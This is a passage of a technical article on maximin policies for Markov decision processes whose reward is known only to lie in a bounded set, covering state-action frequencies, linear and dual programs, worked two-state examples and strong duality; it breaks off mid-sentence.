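# Planning against the worst reward in a bounded set: maximin policies for Markov decision processes

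## Markov decision processes, their linear programs and the maximin question

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a planner who makes a sequence of decisions in a world that responds partly by chance. At each step the planner sees the current state, picks an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, at first for problems such as inventory management, and they are now also the basic model of reinforcement learning. The classical theory assumes that the reward function is known, but in practice a planner may know fairly well how actions change the world and much less well what each outcome is worth. One cautious response is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over the reward functions that remain possible. For many sets of possible rewards, a change of variables that is already useful when the reward is known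 makes it possible to compute this policy with a linear program (the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints).

### States, actions and return

An MDP has finitely many states and actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. The start distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is what the planner receives for taking $a$ in $s$. In some versions the reward also depends on the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that a planner who knows the transitions can replace such a reward with its average over next states without loss of generality.

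A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state, taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A deterministic stationary policy fixes one action for each state.

Rewards arrive for ever, so the model needs a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total reward:

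$$R(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discounted return equals the expected undiscounted total reward of a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Grand-Clément dates this interpretation to the first models of the 1950s. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the process lasts two steps on average.

### State-action frequencies and flow constraints

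As a function of the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, the return is awkward. It contains products of probabilities chosen at different states, and in general it is neither concave nor convex. The standard way round this is to count visits. The state-action frequency

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected reward at time $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, adding over $t$ and swapping the order of the two sums (which discounting permits) gives

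$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\mu^{\pi}\cdot r .$$

The return is the inner product of the reward and the frequencies, so it is linear in the frequencies for a fixed reward and linear in the reward for a fixed policy. For example, if the true reward is the average of two candidates, every policy's return is the average of its returns under the two.

Which vectors $\mu$ can a policy actually produce? A visit to state $s'$ either happens at time 0, with probability $p_0(s')$, or follows a visit to some other state (or to $s'$ itself) one step earlier, in which case it carries one more factor of $\gamma$. Total visits to $s'$ therefore satisfy

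$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s'.$$

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the discounted flow out of $s'$ and the right side is the flow in. Adding them over all states shows that the frequencies always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the expected length of the process.

Every policy obeys the flow constraints. The converse also holds: any non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies them belongs to some policy, and a division recovers it:

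$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\mu(s,b)} .$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never visits the state and can choose any action there. The policy has the frequencies $\mu$ because, once its action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints become equations in the state totals $\sum_a \mu(s,a)$, with one equation per state. Since $\gamma<1$, these equations have exactly one solution. The state totals of $\mu$ and of the policy's own frequencies both solve them, so the two sets of frequencies are equal. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites the result as Theorem 6.9.1 of Puterman's textbook.

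The attainable frequencies thus form a polytope $\mathcal{Q}$, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Policies that depend on the whole history also produce points of $\mathcal{Q}$, so for each of them some stationary policy has the same frequencies, and hence the same return under every reward function. A planner who does not know the reward can therefore consider only stationary policies.

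### The two-state example

A small example illustrates these ideas and is reused later with different reward sets. There are two states, A and B, the discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$, and the agent starts in A. In A it has two actions. "Stay" keeps it in A and gives a reward of $a$. "Go" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B, where it remains forever and receives $b$ at every step.

Write $x$ for the frequency of staying. The flow constraint for A is

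$$x+\mu(\text{go})=1+\tfrac12 x ,$$

so going has frequency $1-x/2$. The constraint for B is

$$\mu(B)=\tfrac12\,\mu(\text{go})+\tfrac12\,\mu(B),$$

so B has frequency $1-x/2$ as well. Non-negativity confines $x$ to the interval from 0 to 2, and the return is

$$ax+b\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right).$$

The formula is easy to check by hand for two policies. An agent that always stays earns $a(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=2a$, which matches the formula at $x=2$. An agent that goes at once earns nothing on the first step and then $b(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=b$, which matches the formula at $x=0$.

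At the midpoint, $x=1$, the division above gives a probability of staying of $1/(1+\tfrac12)=2/3$ at each visit to A. Another policy with $x=1$ stays on the first step with probability 1/2 and, if it stays, keeps staying forever. The two policies behave differently from step to step, but they have the same frequencies and therefore the same return for every $a$ and $b$. Tossing a fair coin at *every* visit instead gives $x=2/3$. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, always staying earns 2, going at once earns 0, and tossing the coin at every visit earns 2/3, not their average of 1. The return is linear in $x$ but not in the probability of staying.

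### Two linear programs for a known reward

When the reward is known, the best policy solves the *frequency program*:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow constraints and } \mu\ge 0 .$$

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of $\mathcal{Q}$ are the frequencies of deterministic stationary policies, so a planner who knows the reward never needs to randomise.

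The *value program* reaches the same optimum from the other side. Its variables $v(s)$ put a value on each state:

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{s}p_0(s)\,v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a .$$

The linear program minimises, even though the aim is a high return, because the optimal values are the smallest feasible choice of $v$. The constraints require $v(s)$ to be at least what the agent would get by taking any one action and then collecting $v$ at the next state. If $v$ meets them all, replacing each $v(s)$ by the largest of its right-hand sides raises no value. Repeating the replacement never raises a value either, and each round multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most $\gamma$. Every feasible $v$ therefore lies at or above the optimal values.

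Each program is the dual of the other. Their optimal objectives are equal, and the variables of each are the multipliers on the constraints of the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets $v(s)$ as the shadow price of state $s$, the amount by which the optimal return would rise for each extra unit of flow into that state. The frequency $\mu(s,a)$ is the multiplier on the value constraint for the pair $(s,a)$, and it can be positive only where that constraint holds with equality. We can therefore get a policy from the values, as *SPOT* (2025) describes, by taking an action in each state whose constraint holds with equality.

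In the two-state example the value constraints reduce to $v(B)\ge 2b$, $v(A)\ge 2a$ and $v(A)\ge \tfrac12 v(B)$. The smallest solution is $v(B)=2b$ and $v(A)=\max(2a,b)$. The frequency program maximises $b+x(a-b/2)$ over $0\le x\le 2$, and its optimum is also $\max(2a,b)$.

An optimal solution of the value program can lead to a suboptimal policy when the start distribution puts no weight on some state. In the example, it puts no weight on B, so the objective is $v(A)$ alone. Let $a=b=1$. The optimum is $v(A)=2$, and any $v(B)$ from 2 to 4 attains it. At $v(B)=4$ the constraints for both actions in A are tight, and a planner who breaks the tie in favour of "go" gets a return of 1 instead of 2. Grand-Clément gives a similar case and for this reason minimises the plain sum $\sum_s v(s)$, whose only solution is the vector of optimal values. The frequency program avoids this problem because its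 solution belongs to a policy that attains the optimum.

In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne introduced unknowns $x_{ij}$ for the joint probability of state $i$ and decision $j$, which were precursors of state-action frequencies. In his 1960 article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, he worked through an inventory problem and was cautious about promising any computational gain. Manne averaged rewards over time; Grand-Clément credits both programs for discounted rewards to d'Epenoux, also in 1960. General linear programming algorithms solve either program in time polynomial in the size of the input. For a fixed discount factor, there are also methods whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, and not on how many digits the rewards have, as Zhong and Ye (2026) recount in *Linear Programming Representations and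 Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

### The maximin question

The reward function, taken as given so far, is often unknown. Regan and Boutilier (2009) explain why in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP needs a number for every state and action, and people find it very hard to turn a sense of "good" and "bad" into exact numbers. They also tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, and rate a state highly because it leads somewhere good. Transitions can be estimated from data, but nobody can directly observe a user's reward function outside very special settings.

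The planner instead has partial information, which defines a reward set $R$ containing the reward functions it considers possible. An expert may supply upper and lower bounds. A user's answers to questions may rule out some rewards, as may observed behaviour if we assume the user acts sensibly. More recently, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences between trajectories to narrow down the parameters of a linear reward model, and analyses the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. $R$ is often a polytope of rewards that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, as in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012).

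The planner could simply pick one member of $R$ as a best estimate, the nominal reward, and optimise for that. But a policy that is optimal for a nominal model can do badly when the truth differs, as Zhong and Ye point out. The maximin approach scores each policy by its security level, the lowest return it has over the whole of $R$. A maximin policy is one whose security level is as high as possible, and it solves

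$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{r\in R}\ \mu\cdot r .$$

The optimum of this problem is the maximin value. The set $R$ has to be bounded for the question to make sense in general. If the rewards of some unavoidable state could be arbitrarily low, every policy would have a security level of minus infinity, and there would be nothing to choose between them. (The set should also contain its boundary, so that a worst reward exists.)

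The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities and the start distribution but not the reward, so $\mathcal{Q}$ is the same polytope whichever reward in $R$ is the true one. Uncertain transitions would change $\mathcal{Q}$, and the return is not linear in the transition probabilities, which is why Grand-Clément finds uncertain rewards the easier case.

Suppose, in the two-state example, that the planner knows $a=1$ but knows only that $b$ lies between 1 and 3. The frequency of B is never negative, so $b=1$ is a worst case for every policy (if the agent never leaves A, the return does not depend on $b$). The security level is then $x+1-x/2=1+x/2$, and the maximin policy is to stay in A for ever, with a guaranteed return of 2. Going at once would earn 3 if $b=3$ but only 1 if $b=1$, so the planner gives up one unit in the first case to gain one in the second. Whether that trade is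 sensible depends on how likely one thinks the low values of $b$ are, which the maximin criterion ignores because it attaches no probabilities to the members of $R$. Regan and Boutilier object that maximin leads to conservative policies, because it optimises against the worst possible reward. They prefer minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall, over all rewards in $R$, from the return of the best policy for that reward.

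Writers on the subject usually describe the inner minimisation as the move of an adversary, also known as "Nature", who wants the planner to do badly. The planner commits to a policy; the adversary looks at it and picks the reward function in $R$ that hurts it most. The adversary picks once, for the whole run, and cannot set a new reward function at each step. The planner, for its part, sees states and actions along the way but not the payments, from which it might otherwise work out which reward is true and adapt. (For some sets $R$ seeing the payments would raise the guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that it would not when $R$ is convex as well as closed and bounded.)

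The adversary is a device for computing a guarantee and need not exist. When a user's preferences are only partly known, for example, the true reward does not depend on which policy the planner picks. If the true reward lies in $R$, the maximin policy earns at least the maximin value in expectation, though a single run may earn less. There is no guarantee if the true reward lies outside $R$. In some problems the adversary is real. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, plan paths for a robot through an area where an opponent places the sensors, and a competent opponent would bring about the worst case.

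## A choice between two possible reward functions

Grand-Clément's smallest example of an uncertain reward has one state and two actions. Under the first reward function, $r_1$, action $a_1$ earns 1 at every step and $a_2$ earns nothing. Under $r_2$, the rewards are swapped. The planner knows that one of the two functions is true, but not which, and it doesn't see its rewards as it acts.

### Why the planner randomises

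A stationary policy in this problem is a single number, the probability $x$ of playing $a_1$. The two actions have frequencies $x/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-x)/(1-\gamma)$, and these are also the policy's returns under $r_1$ and $r_2$. Its security level is therefore

$$\frac{\min(x,\,1-x)}{1-\gamma},$$

which rises until $x=1/2$ and then falls. The maximin policy plays each action half the time. With $\gamma=0.9$ it guarantees a return of 5, whereas always playing the same action earns 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other, for a security level of 0.

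If the reward is known, some corner of $\mathcal{Q}$ is always best. But the security level is the minimum of two linear functions, and here it is highest where they cross, halfway between the corners.

The coin helps because the adversary knows $x$ but has to choose the reward before the coin lands. The guarantee of 5 applies only to the expected return. A planner could instead toss the coin once at the start and repeat the chosen action forever. This gives the same frequencies and the same guarantee as a fresh toss at each step, so the maximin criterion ranks the two methods equally. But with a single toss every run earns either 10 or 0, whereas with fresh tosses the return has a standard deviation of only about 1.1.

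A planner whose actions can depend on the time step may not need to randomise. With $\gamma=1/2$, playing $a_1$ once and $a_2$ ever after earns 1 under $r_1$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$ under $r_2$, which is the maximin value. In this case, the planner has to randomise only if its policy must be stationary.

The even split comes from the symmetry of the problem. In the two-state example, suppose $(a,b)$ is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,2)$. If the agent stays in A with frequency $f$, its returns are $f$ and $2-f$, so the best guarantee is 1, at $f=1$. As calculated earlier, a stationary agent reaches that frequency by staying with probability 2/3 at each visit, not 1/2.

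### A stationary policy is enough

Grand-Clément proves that a policy with memory cannot guarantee more than 5 in the one-state problem, and that memory does not improve the best guarantee in any finite MDP with known transitions, provided that $R$ is compact (closed and bounded).

As noted earlier, every policy, even one that depends on the past, has the same frequencies as some stationary policy. The two therefore have the same lowest return over $R$, so no policy can do better than every stationary one. A best stationary policy exists because the lowest return varies continuously with $\mu$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ is closed and bounded.

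Each assumption has its own place in this argument:

- Since $R$ is closed and bounded, every policy has a worst reward, and the security level is continuous in $\mu$.
- Since the planner knows the transitions, two policies cannot have equal frequencies under one set of transition probabilities and different ones under another.
- Since the planner does not see its rewards, a policy has the same frequencies whichever reward is true. If it reacted to its earnings, no single $\mu$ would describe it.

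The argument does not use convexity. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) had already stated the result for sets that are both convex and compact. In their proof, they look for a stationary policy that matches the original policy's probabilities at every step, which stationary policies generally cannot do. For instance, no stationary policy reproduces "play $a_1$ once, then $a_2$ for ever". Matching every step is unnecessary, because the return depends only on the discounted totals, which a stationary policy can always match.

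### Letting the adversary move first

So far the planner has committed to a policy and the adversary has replied. If the adversary commits first, the planner can optimise for a reward it knows, and it earns

$$\min_{r\in R}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mu\cdot r .$$

A planner who chooses a policy after learning the reward earns at least the maximin value, since the extra information can't hurt. The planner may earn much more: when $R$ contains only $r_1$ and $r_2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, moving second earns 10, while the maximin value is 5.

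If we add every mixture $t\,r_1+(1-t)\,r_2$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, so that $a_1$ earns $t$ and $a_2$ earns $1-t$, the set becomes convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. The maximin value is still 5, because a fixed policy's return is linear in $r$ and so is lowest at $r_1$ or $r_2$. But an adversary who moves first can now choose $t=1/2$. Both actions then earn 1/2 and every policy returns 5, so the order of play no longer matters.

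Grand-Clément shows that this happens whenever $R$ is convex and compact:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{r\in R}\ \mu\cdot r\;=\;\min_{r\in R}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mu\cdot r .$$

This equality is known as strong duality. He derives it from Sion's minimax theorem, which allows the swap if both players choose from convex compact sets and the objective is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's (the theorem's actual conditions are slightly weaker). The product $\mu\cdot r$ is linear in each argument and $\mathcal{Q}$ is always convex and compact, so he only needs to assume that $R$ is convex and compact.

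Because $\mathcal{Q}$ has finitely many corners, we can also prove the equality directly. Let $V$ be the maximin value and let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ be the corners, which are the frequencies of the deterministic stationary policies. Each reward $r$ gives a list of $K$ returns, $(\mu_1\cdot r,\dots,\mu_K\cdot r)$. Let $C$ be the set of lists given by the rewards in $R$, and let $D$ be the set of all lists with no entry above $V$.

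Suppose first that $C$ and $D$ have a list in common. Then there is a reward $r^*$ under which every deterministic stationary policy earns at most $V$. Every other policy also earns at most $V$ under $r^*$, since its frequencies are a weighted average of the corners. An adversary who moves first can choose $r^*$, so the planner earns no more than $V$, and the two sides are equal.

Suppose instead that $C$ and $D$ have no list in common. Both sets are convex ($C$ because $R$ is), $C$ is compact and $D$ is closed, so a hyperplane separates them. This means there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ for which the weighted sum of every list in $C$ exceeds that of every list in $D$ by some fixed margin. No weight is negative, because the entries of lists in $D$ can be as low as we like, and we can scale the weights to add up to 1. The highest weighted average in $D$ is then $V$, so every list in $C$ has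 a weighted average above $V$. That average is the return of the policy with frequencies $\sum_k w_k\mu_k$, so this policy would have a security level above $V$, which contradicts the definition of $V$.

The one-state problem has two corners, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the lists $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. Neither lies in $D$, the region where no entry exceeds 5. The segment between them touches $D$ at $(5,5)$, the list for $t=1/2$.

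A maximin policy and the reward $r^*$ form a saddle point, meaning that neither the planner nor the adversary gains by changing its choice alone. The maximin policy is therefore a best reply to $r^*$, but finding $r^*$ and optimising for it is not enough, because other best replies can have a much lower security level. For example, always playing $a_1$ is a best reply to $t=1/2$, but its security level is 0.

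### If the planner sees its rewards

Go back to the set that contains only $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let the planner observe what it earns. It can toss a coin for its first action, repeat that action for ever if it earned 1, and switch for ever if it earned 0. Under either reward function its expected return is

$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. No policy guarantees more. Averaged over the two reward functions, the first step earns 1/2 whatever the planner does, and the later steps can add at most 9. A planner who knew the reward from the start would earn 10, so not knowing it now costs 0.5, where it used to cost 5.

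Grand-Clément admits that this makes the result about stationary policies look puzzling, but that result assumes the planner does not observe its rewards. In a one-state problem, the planner learns nothing from past states and actions except what it did itself.

When $R$ is convex, the advantage of observing rewards disappears. The adversary can choose $t=1/2$, where each action earns 1/2, so the planner gains nothing by identifying the reward. More generally, by strong duality, no policy earns more than $V$ under the reward $r^*$, even if it was designed with knowledge of $r^*$. Observing rewards therefore can't raise the guarantee above $V$, which a stationary policy already achieves.

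A planner facing a convex set can still benefit from using the rewards it observes. In the one-state problem, the first reward reveals $t$. A planner who tosses a coin to choose the first action and then always plays the better one earns $\tfrac12+9\max(t,1-t)$ at $\gamma=0.9$. This is 5 in the worst case, $t=\tfrac12$, and more for every other $t$, while tossing the coin at every step earns 5 for all $t$. Both policies are maximin, so the criterion doesn't favor the one that learns.

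Adding all the mixtures to $R$ doesn't change the planner's problem if the rewards are hidden, but it can destroy a guarantee if they are visible. It then matters whether the true reward could be a mixture. A reward function that always gives the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is different from a lottery that selects one of them and keeps it. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies such lotteries. One of several reward functions is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the agent sees its rewards but not which function was drawn, so the problem is partially observable.

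If chance draws $r_1$ or $r_2$ with equal probability, both actions earn 1/2 on average. Planning with that average loses nothing if the planner can't see its rewards, because the return is linear in $r$, but a planner who can see them would earn 5 instead of 9.5. Kwon and colleagues show more generally that the average reward is not enough to find the best policy, which depends on the rewards received so far. Their learning algorithm for two equally likely reward functions therefore also estimates the correlations between the rewards of state-action pairs. In the one-state problem, two payments for the same action in one episode always agree and payments for different actions always differ, and this pattern can't be recovered from the averages. The number of episodes needed to learn the correlations grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, and Kwon and colleagues prove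 that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

### The best policy can depend on the starting state

When the reward is known, some policy is optimal from every starting state at once. A second example from Grand-Clément shows that a maximin planner may have no such policy. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and $\gamma=0$, so only the first step counts. A single unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 determines the rewards in both states:

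| State | Reward for $a_1$ | Reward for $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| $s_1$ | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

Suppose the planner plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ in $s_0$ and probability $y$ in $s_1$. If it starts in $s_1$, its return is $(1-y)(2t-1)$. The worst case is $t=0$, which gives $y-1$. The planner should therefore set $y=1$, always playing $a_1$ there, which guarantees a return of 0.

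Now let it start in either state with probability 1/2. Its return is

$$\tfrac12\big[x(1-t)-(1-x)+(1-y)(2t-1)\big].$$

In $s_0$, $a_1$ always earns more than $a_2$, so $x=1$. The remaining expression is linear in $t$, so its minimum is either $y/2$, at $t=0$, or $(1-y)/2$, at $t=1$. The smaller of these two values is greatest at $y=1/2$, where the guarantee is 0.25.

With $x=1$ and $y=1/2$, the planner earns exactly 0.25 for every $t$. A high $t$ lowers the reward in $s_0$ but raises the reward for $a_2$ in $s_1$, so playing $a_2$ half the time in $s_1$ offsets a poor reward in $s_0$. A planner who is certain to start in $s_1$ has no such risk to offset, and could lose 0.5 by playing $a_2$ half the time.

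Before a planner knows where it will start, its best plan is to randomise in $s_1$. If it solves the maximin problem again once it is in $s_1$, the solution is to play $a_1$. But a planner that always re-solves the problem in this way follows the policy $x=y=1$, which has a guarantee of 0 before the start, compared with 0.25 for the best plan.

The difficulty arises because the adversary must use the same $t$ in both states. If it could choose a separate $t$ for each state, the set would be rectangular, and it would choose $t=1$ in $s_0$ and $t=0$ in $s_1$. Playing $a_1$ in both states would then be best from any start. Gadot and colleagues show that the usual robust version of dynamic programming, which finds the worst reward one state at a time, effectively solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing $R$. Here it would return a value of 0 and a policy that plays $a_1$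 in both states, although a planner can guarantee 0.25 by treating the two states together.

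## Rewards bounded by linear constraints: the dual program and what the bounds do

In the two-state example, suppose a user tells the planner that staying in A is worth between 0 and 2 per step and being in B between 0 and 4. The user adds that $2a+b$ is at least 3, so the two rewards can't both be low. These constraints are all linear, so the possible pairs $(a,b)$ form a polytope, here a rectangle with one corner cut off.

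An agent that stays with frequency $x=1$ has return $a+b/2$. Halving the inequality $2a+b\ge 3$ gives $a+b/2\ge 1.5$, so the agent earns at least 1.5 whichever pair is true. This gives its guarantee without searching the set for the worst reward. The same method works for every policy and every polytope, and it turns the maximin problem into a single linear program.

### Bounding the return with the inequalities

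Write the reward set as

$$R=\{r : Cr\ge d\}.$$

Here $r$ is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair. Each row $c_i$ of the matrix $C$ holds the coefficients of one inequality, and $d_i$ is its right-hand side. We can write an upper bound $r(s,a)\le u$ as $-r(s,a)\ge -u$, and an equation as two inequalities. For now, we assume that $R$ is non-empty and bounded.

Fix a policy with frequencies $\mu$. Its security level is the minimum of $\mu\cdot r$ over all $r$ with $Cr\ge d$. Multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight $y_i$ and add them up. Every $r$ in $R$ then satisfies

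$$\Big(\sum_i y_i\,c_i\Big)\cdot r\ \ge\ \sum_i y_i\,d_i .$$

If the weights make the vector in brackets equal to $\mu$, the left side is the policy's return and the right side is a lower bound on it. In matrix form this condition is $C^{\top}y=\mu$, and the bound is $d\cdot y$. Maximising $d\cdot y$ over all $y\ge 0$ with $C^{\top}y=\mu$ gives the best such bound.

No reward in $R$ gives a return below this bound, but we still have to show that some reward attains it. Let $\bar r$ be a worst reward for the policy, and call an inequality tight if it holds with equality at $\bar r$. Suppose $\mu$ were not a combination of the tight rows with non-negative weights. Then, by Farkas's lemma (a standard result about linear inequalities), there would be a direction $z$ with $c_i\cdot z\ge 0$ for every tight row and $\mu\cdot z<0$. A small enough step from $\bar r$ along $z$ would break no inequality,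 because $c_i\cdot z\ge 0$ for the tight rows and the other inequalities hold strictly at $\bar r$. But the step would lower the return, which contradicts the assumption that $\bar r$ is a worst reward.

So $\mu=\sum_i y_i c_i$ for some non-negative weights that are zero on all inequalities that aren't tight. For these weights

$$d\cdot y=\sum_i y_i\,(c_i\cdot\bar r)=\mu\cdot\bar r ,$$

and therefore

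$$\min_{Cr\ge d}\ \mu\cdot r\;=\;\max\{\,d\cdot y \,:\, C^{\top}y=\mu,\ y\ge 0\,\}.$$

When $x=1.2$ in the example, the return is $1.2a+0.4b = 0.4(2a+b)+0.4a$. Since $2a+b\ge 3$ and $a\ge 0$, the return is at least 1.2. Both constraints are tight at $a=0$, $b=3$, which is the worst reward for this policy, so the agent's guarantee is 1.2.

### One program for the policy

The planner wants the $\mu$ with the highest security level. Before the rewriting, this was a maximum over $\mu$ of a minimum over $r$, which isn't a linear program. Now both steps are maximisations and we can do them together:

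$$\max_{\mu,\,y}\ d\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^{\top}y=\mu,\quad y\ge 0,\quad \mu\ge 0\ \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

This joint program is linear. A solver returns $\mu$, and dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives the policy, as before.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, use this substitution in a program that also gives weight to the return under a nominal reward. They assume that each state has its own independent polytope of rewards, and they let a state's reward change between visits. If the reward is fixed for the whole run, the states need not be independent. Grand-Clément requires only a polytope, which may link rewards in different states, as $2a+b\ge 3$ does. Keeping the reward fixed matters when rewards are linked, because an adversary who could change it during the run would set $a=0$ while the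 agent is in A and $b=0$ while it is in B, and every policy would earn nothing.

When each state's rewards have their own constraints, Xu and Mannor can solve the finite-horizon problem by working backwards from the last step, with one small linear program per state. Its variables are the action probabilities $q$ in that state and weights $y$ with $C_s^{\top}y=q$, where $C_s$ is the state's constraint matrix. For long-run average reward, they return to a single large program, assuming that every stationary policy has a single recurring group of states. The flow constraints then no longer include the start distribution or the discount factor, and the frequencies sum to 1. They treat the reward set the same way in all three cases.

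A planner with a short list of candidate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ does not need $C$ and $d$. For that case, Grand-Clément gives a program that maximises a number $t$ subject to $t\le\mu\cdot r_k$ for every $k$ and to the flow constraints. A polytope can also be replaced by a list of its corners, because a linear function is lowest at one of them, but the list can be far too long. With 10 states and 4 actions, separate intervals for all 40 rewards give 80 inequalities and more than a trillion corners. The joint program remains small because it has one variable for each inequality and one for each state-action pair.

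### The adversary's program

Every linear program has a dual, and the dual of the joint program is the adversary's problem. To derive it, attach a multiplier $v(s)$ to the flow constraint of each state and a multiplier $r(s,a)$ to each equation in $C^{\top}y=\mu$. Then add the multiplied constraints to the objective:

$$d\cdot y+\sum_{s'}v(s')\Big[p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s,a)-\sum_a\mu(s',a)\Big]+\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\big[\mu(s,a)-(C^{\top}y)(s,a)\big].$$

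The brackets are zero whenever $\mu$ and $y$ are feasible, so nothing has changed yet. Collecting the terms in $y$ and the terms in $\mu$ gives

$$\sum_s p_0(s)v(s)+\sum_i y_i\,(d_i-c_i\cdot r)+\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')-v(s)\Big].$$

Suppose $r$ satisfies $Cr\ge d$ and $v$ satisfies the value constraints for that $r$. Then the second and third sums can't be positive, and the first is an upper bound on every feasible $d\cdot y$. For any other $r$ and $v$, a large enough $y$ or $\mu$ makes the expression as high as we like, so there is no bound. The lowest upper bound is the optimum of

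$$\min_{r,\,v}\ \sum_s p_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Cr\ge d,\quad v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a .$$

The dual program is the value program with the reward as a variable, so it finds the reward in $R$ under which a planner who knows the reward would earn least. By linear programming duality, its optimum equals that of the joint program, which agrees with the earlier proof that the order of play doesn't matter when $R$ is convex and compact.

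Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, give the finite-horizon version of this program for any convex set of rewards, and credit McMahan and colleagues with an earlier specialised algorithm. General solvers may work poorly on very large problems of this type. The paper's method first computes an upper limit for each state's value from the highest possible rewards. It then expresses the value as a fraction of the way from its lower limit (the return of the best action) to the upper one. Each fraction only has to stay between 0 and 1, which suits gradient methods. Bunel and colleagues tested the method on neural network verification and expect, but have not shown, that it carries over to other problems. The method also assumes smooth functions, and they point out that the maximum over actions isn't smooth.

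A solver that reports multipliers gives the policy and the adversary's reward in one run. Each multiplier is also a rate of change, as the table shows with the values for the two-state example:

| Variable | Constraint it belongs to | Effect it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_i$ | inequality $i$ on the rewards | rise in the guarantee per unit rise in $d_i$ | 1/2 for $2a+b\ge 3$, 0 for the other four |
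| $r(s,a)$ | the equation $(C^{\top}y)(s,a)=\mu(s,a)$ | what one extra visit to the pair would add to the guarantee | $a=0.75$, $b=1.5$ |
| $v(s)$ | flow constraint of state $s$ | rise in the guarantee per extra unit of flow into $s$ | 1.5 for A, 3 for B |
| $\mu(s,a)$ | value constraint of the pair | rise in the guarantee per unit of certain bonus for the pair | 1 for staying, 1/2 for going, 1/2 for B |

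These rates hold for small changes. If a multiplier has several optimal values, an increase and a decrease can have different rates. A multiplier can be positive only if its inequality is tight, so the planner uses only actions that are optimal for the adversary's reward. Likewise, $y_i$ is positive only for inequalities that stop the adversary from doing more damage. A planner who can ask for more information can therefore use the values of $y$ to see which statements about the reward are worth making more precise.

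### Solving the two-state example

The known reward of 0 for going takes two inequalities of its own, which contribute nothing to the objective, so we can leave them out. Put weight $y$ on $2a+b\ge 3$. The combination must have $x$ as its coefficient on $a$ and $1-x/2$ as its coefficient on $b$, and the inequalities $a\ge 0$ and $b\ge 0$ can make up any shortfall at no cost. This works as long as

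$$2y\le x\qquad\text{and}\qquad y\le 1-\tfrac{x}{2},$$

and the bound it gives is $3y$.

Could the upper bounds help? Adding weight to $a\le 2$ or $b\le 4$ reduces a coefficient, which leaves room for a higher $y$. But each extra unit of $y$ adds 3 to the bound, while the weight that makes room for it costs 4 in either case. The best choice is to leave the upper bounds alone, and the security level is

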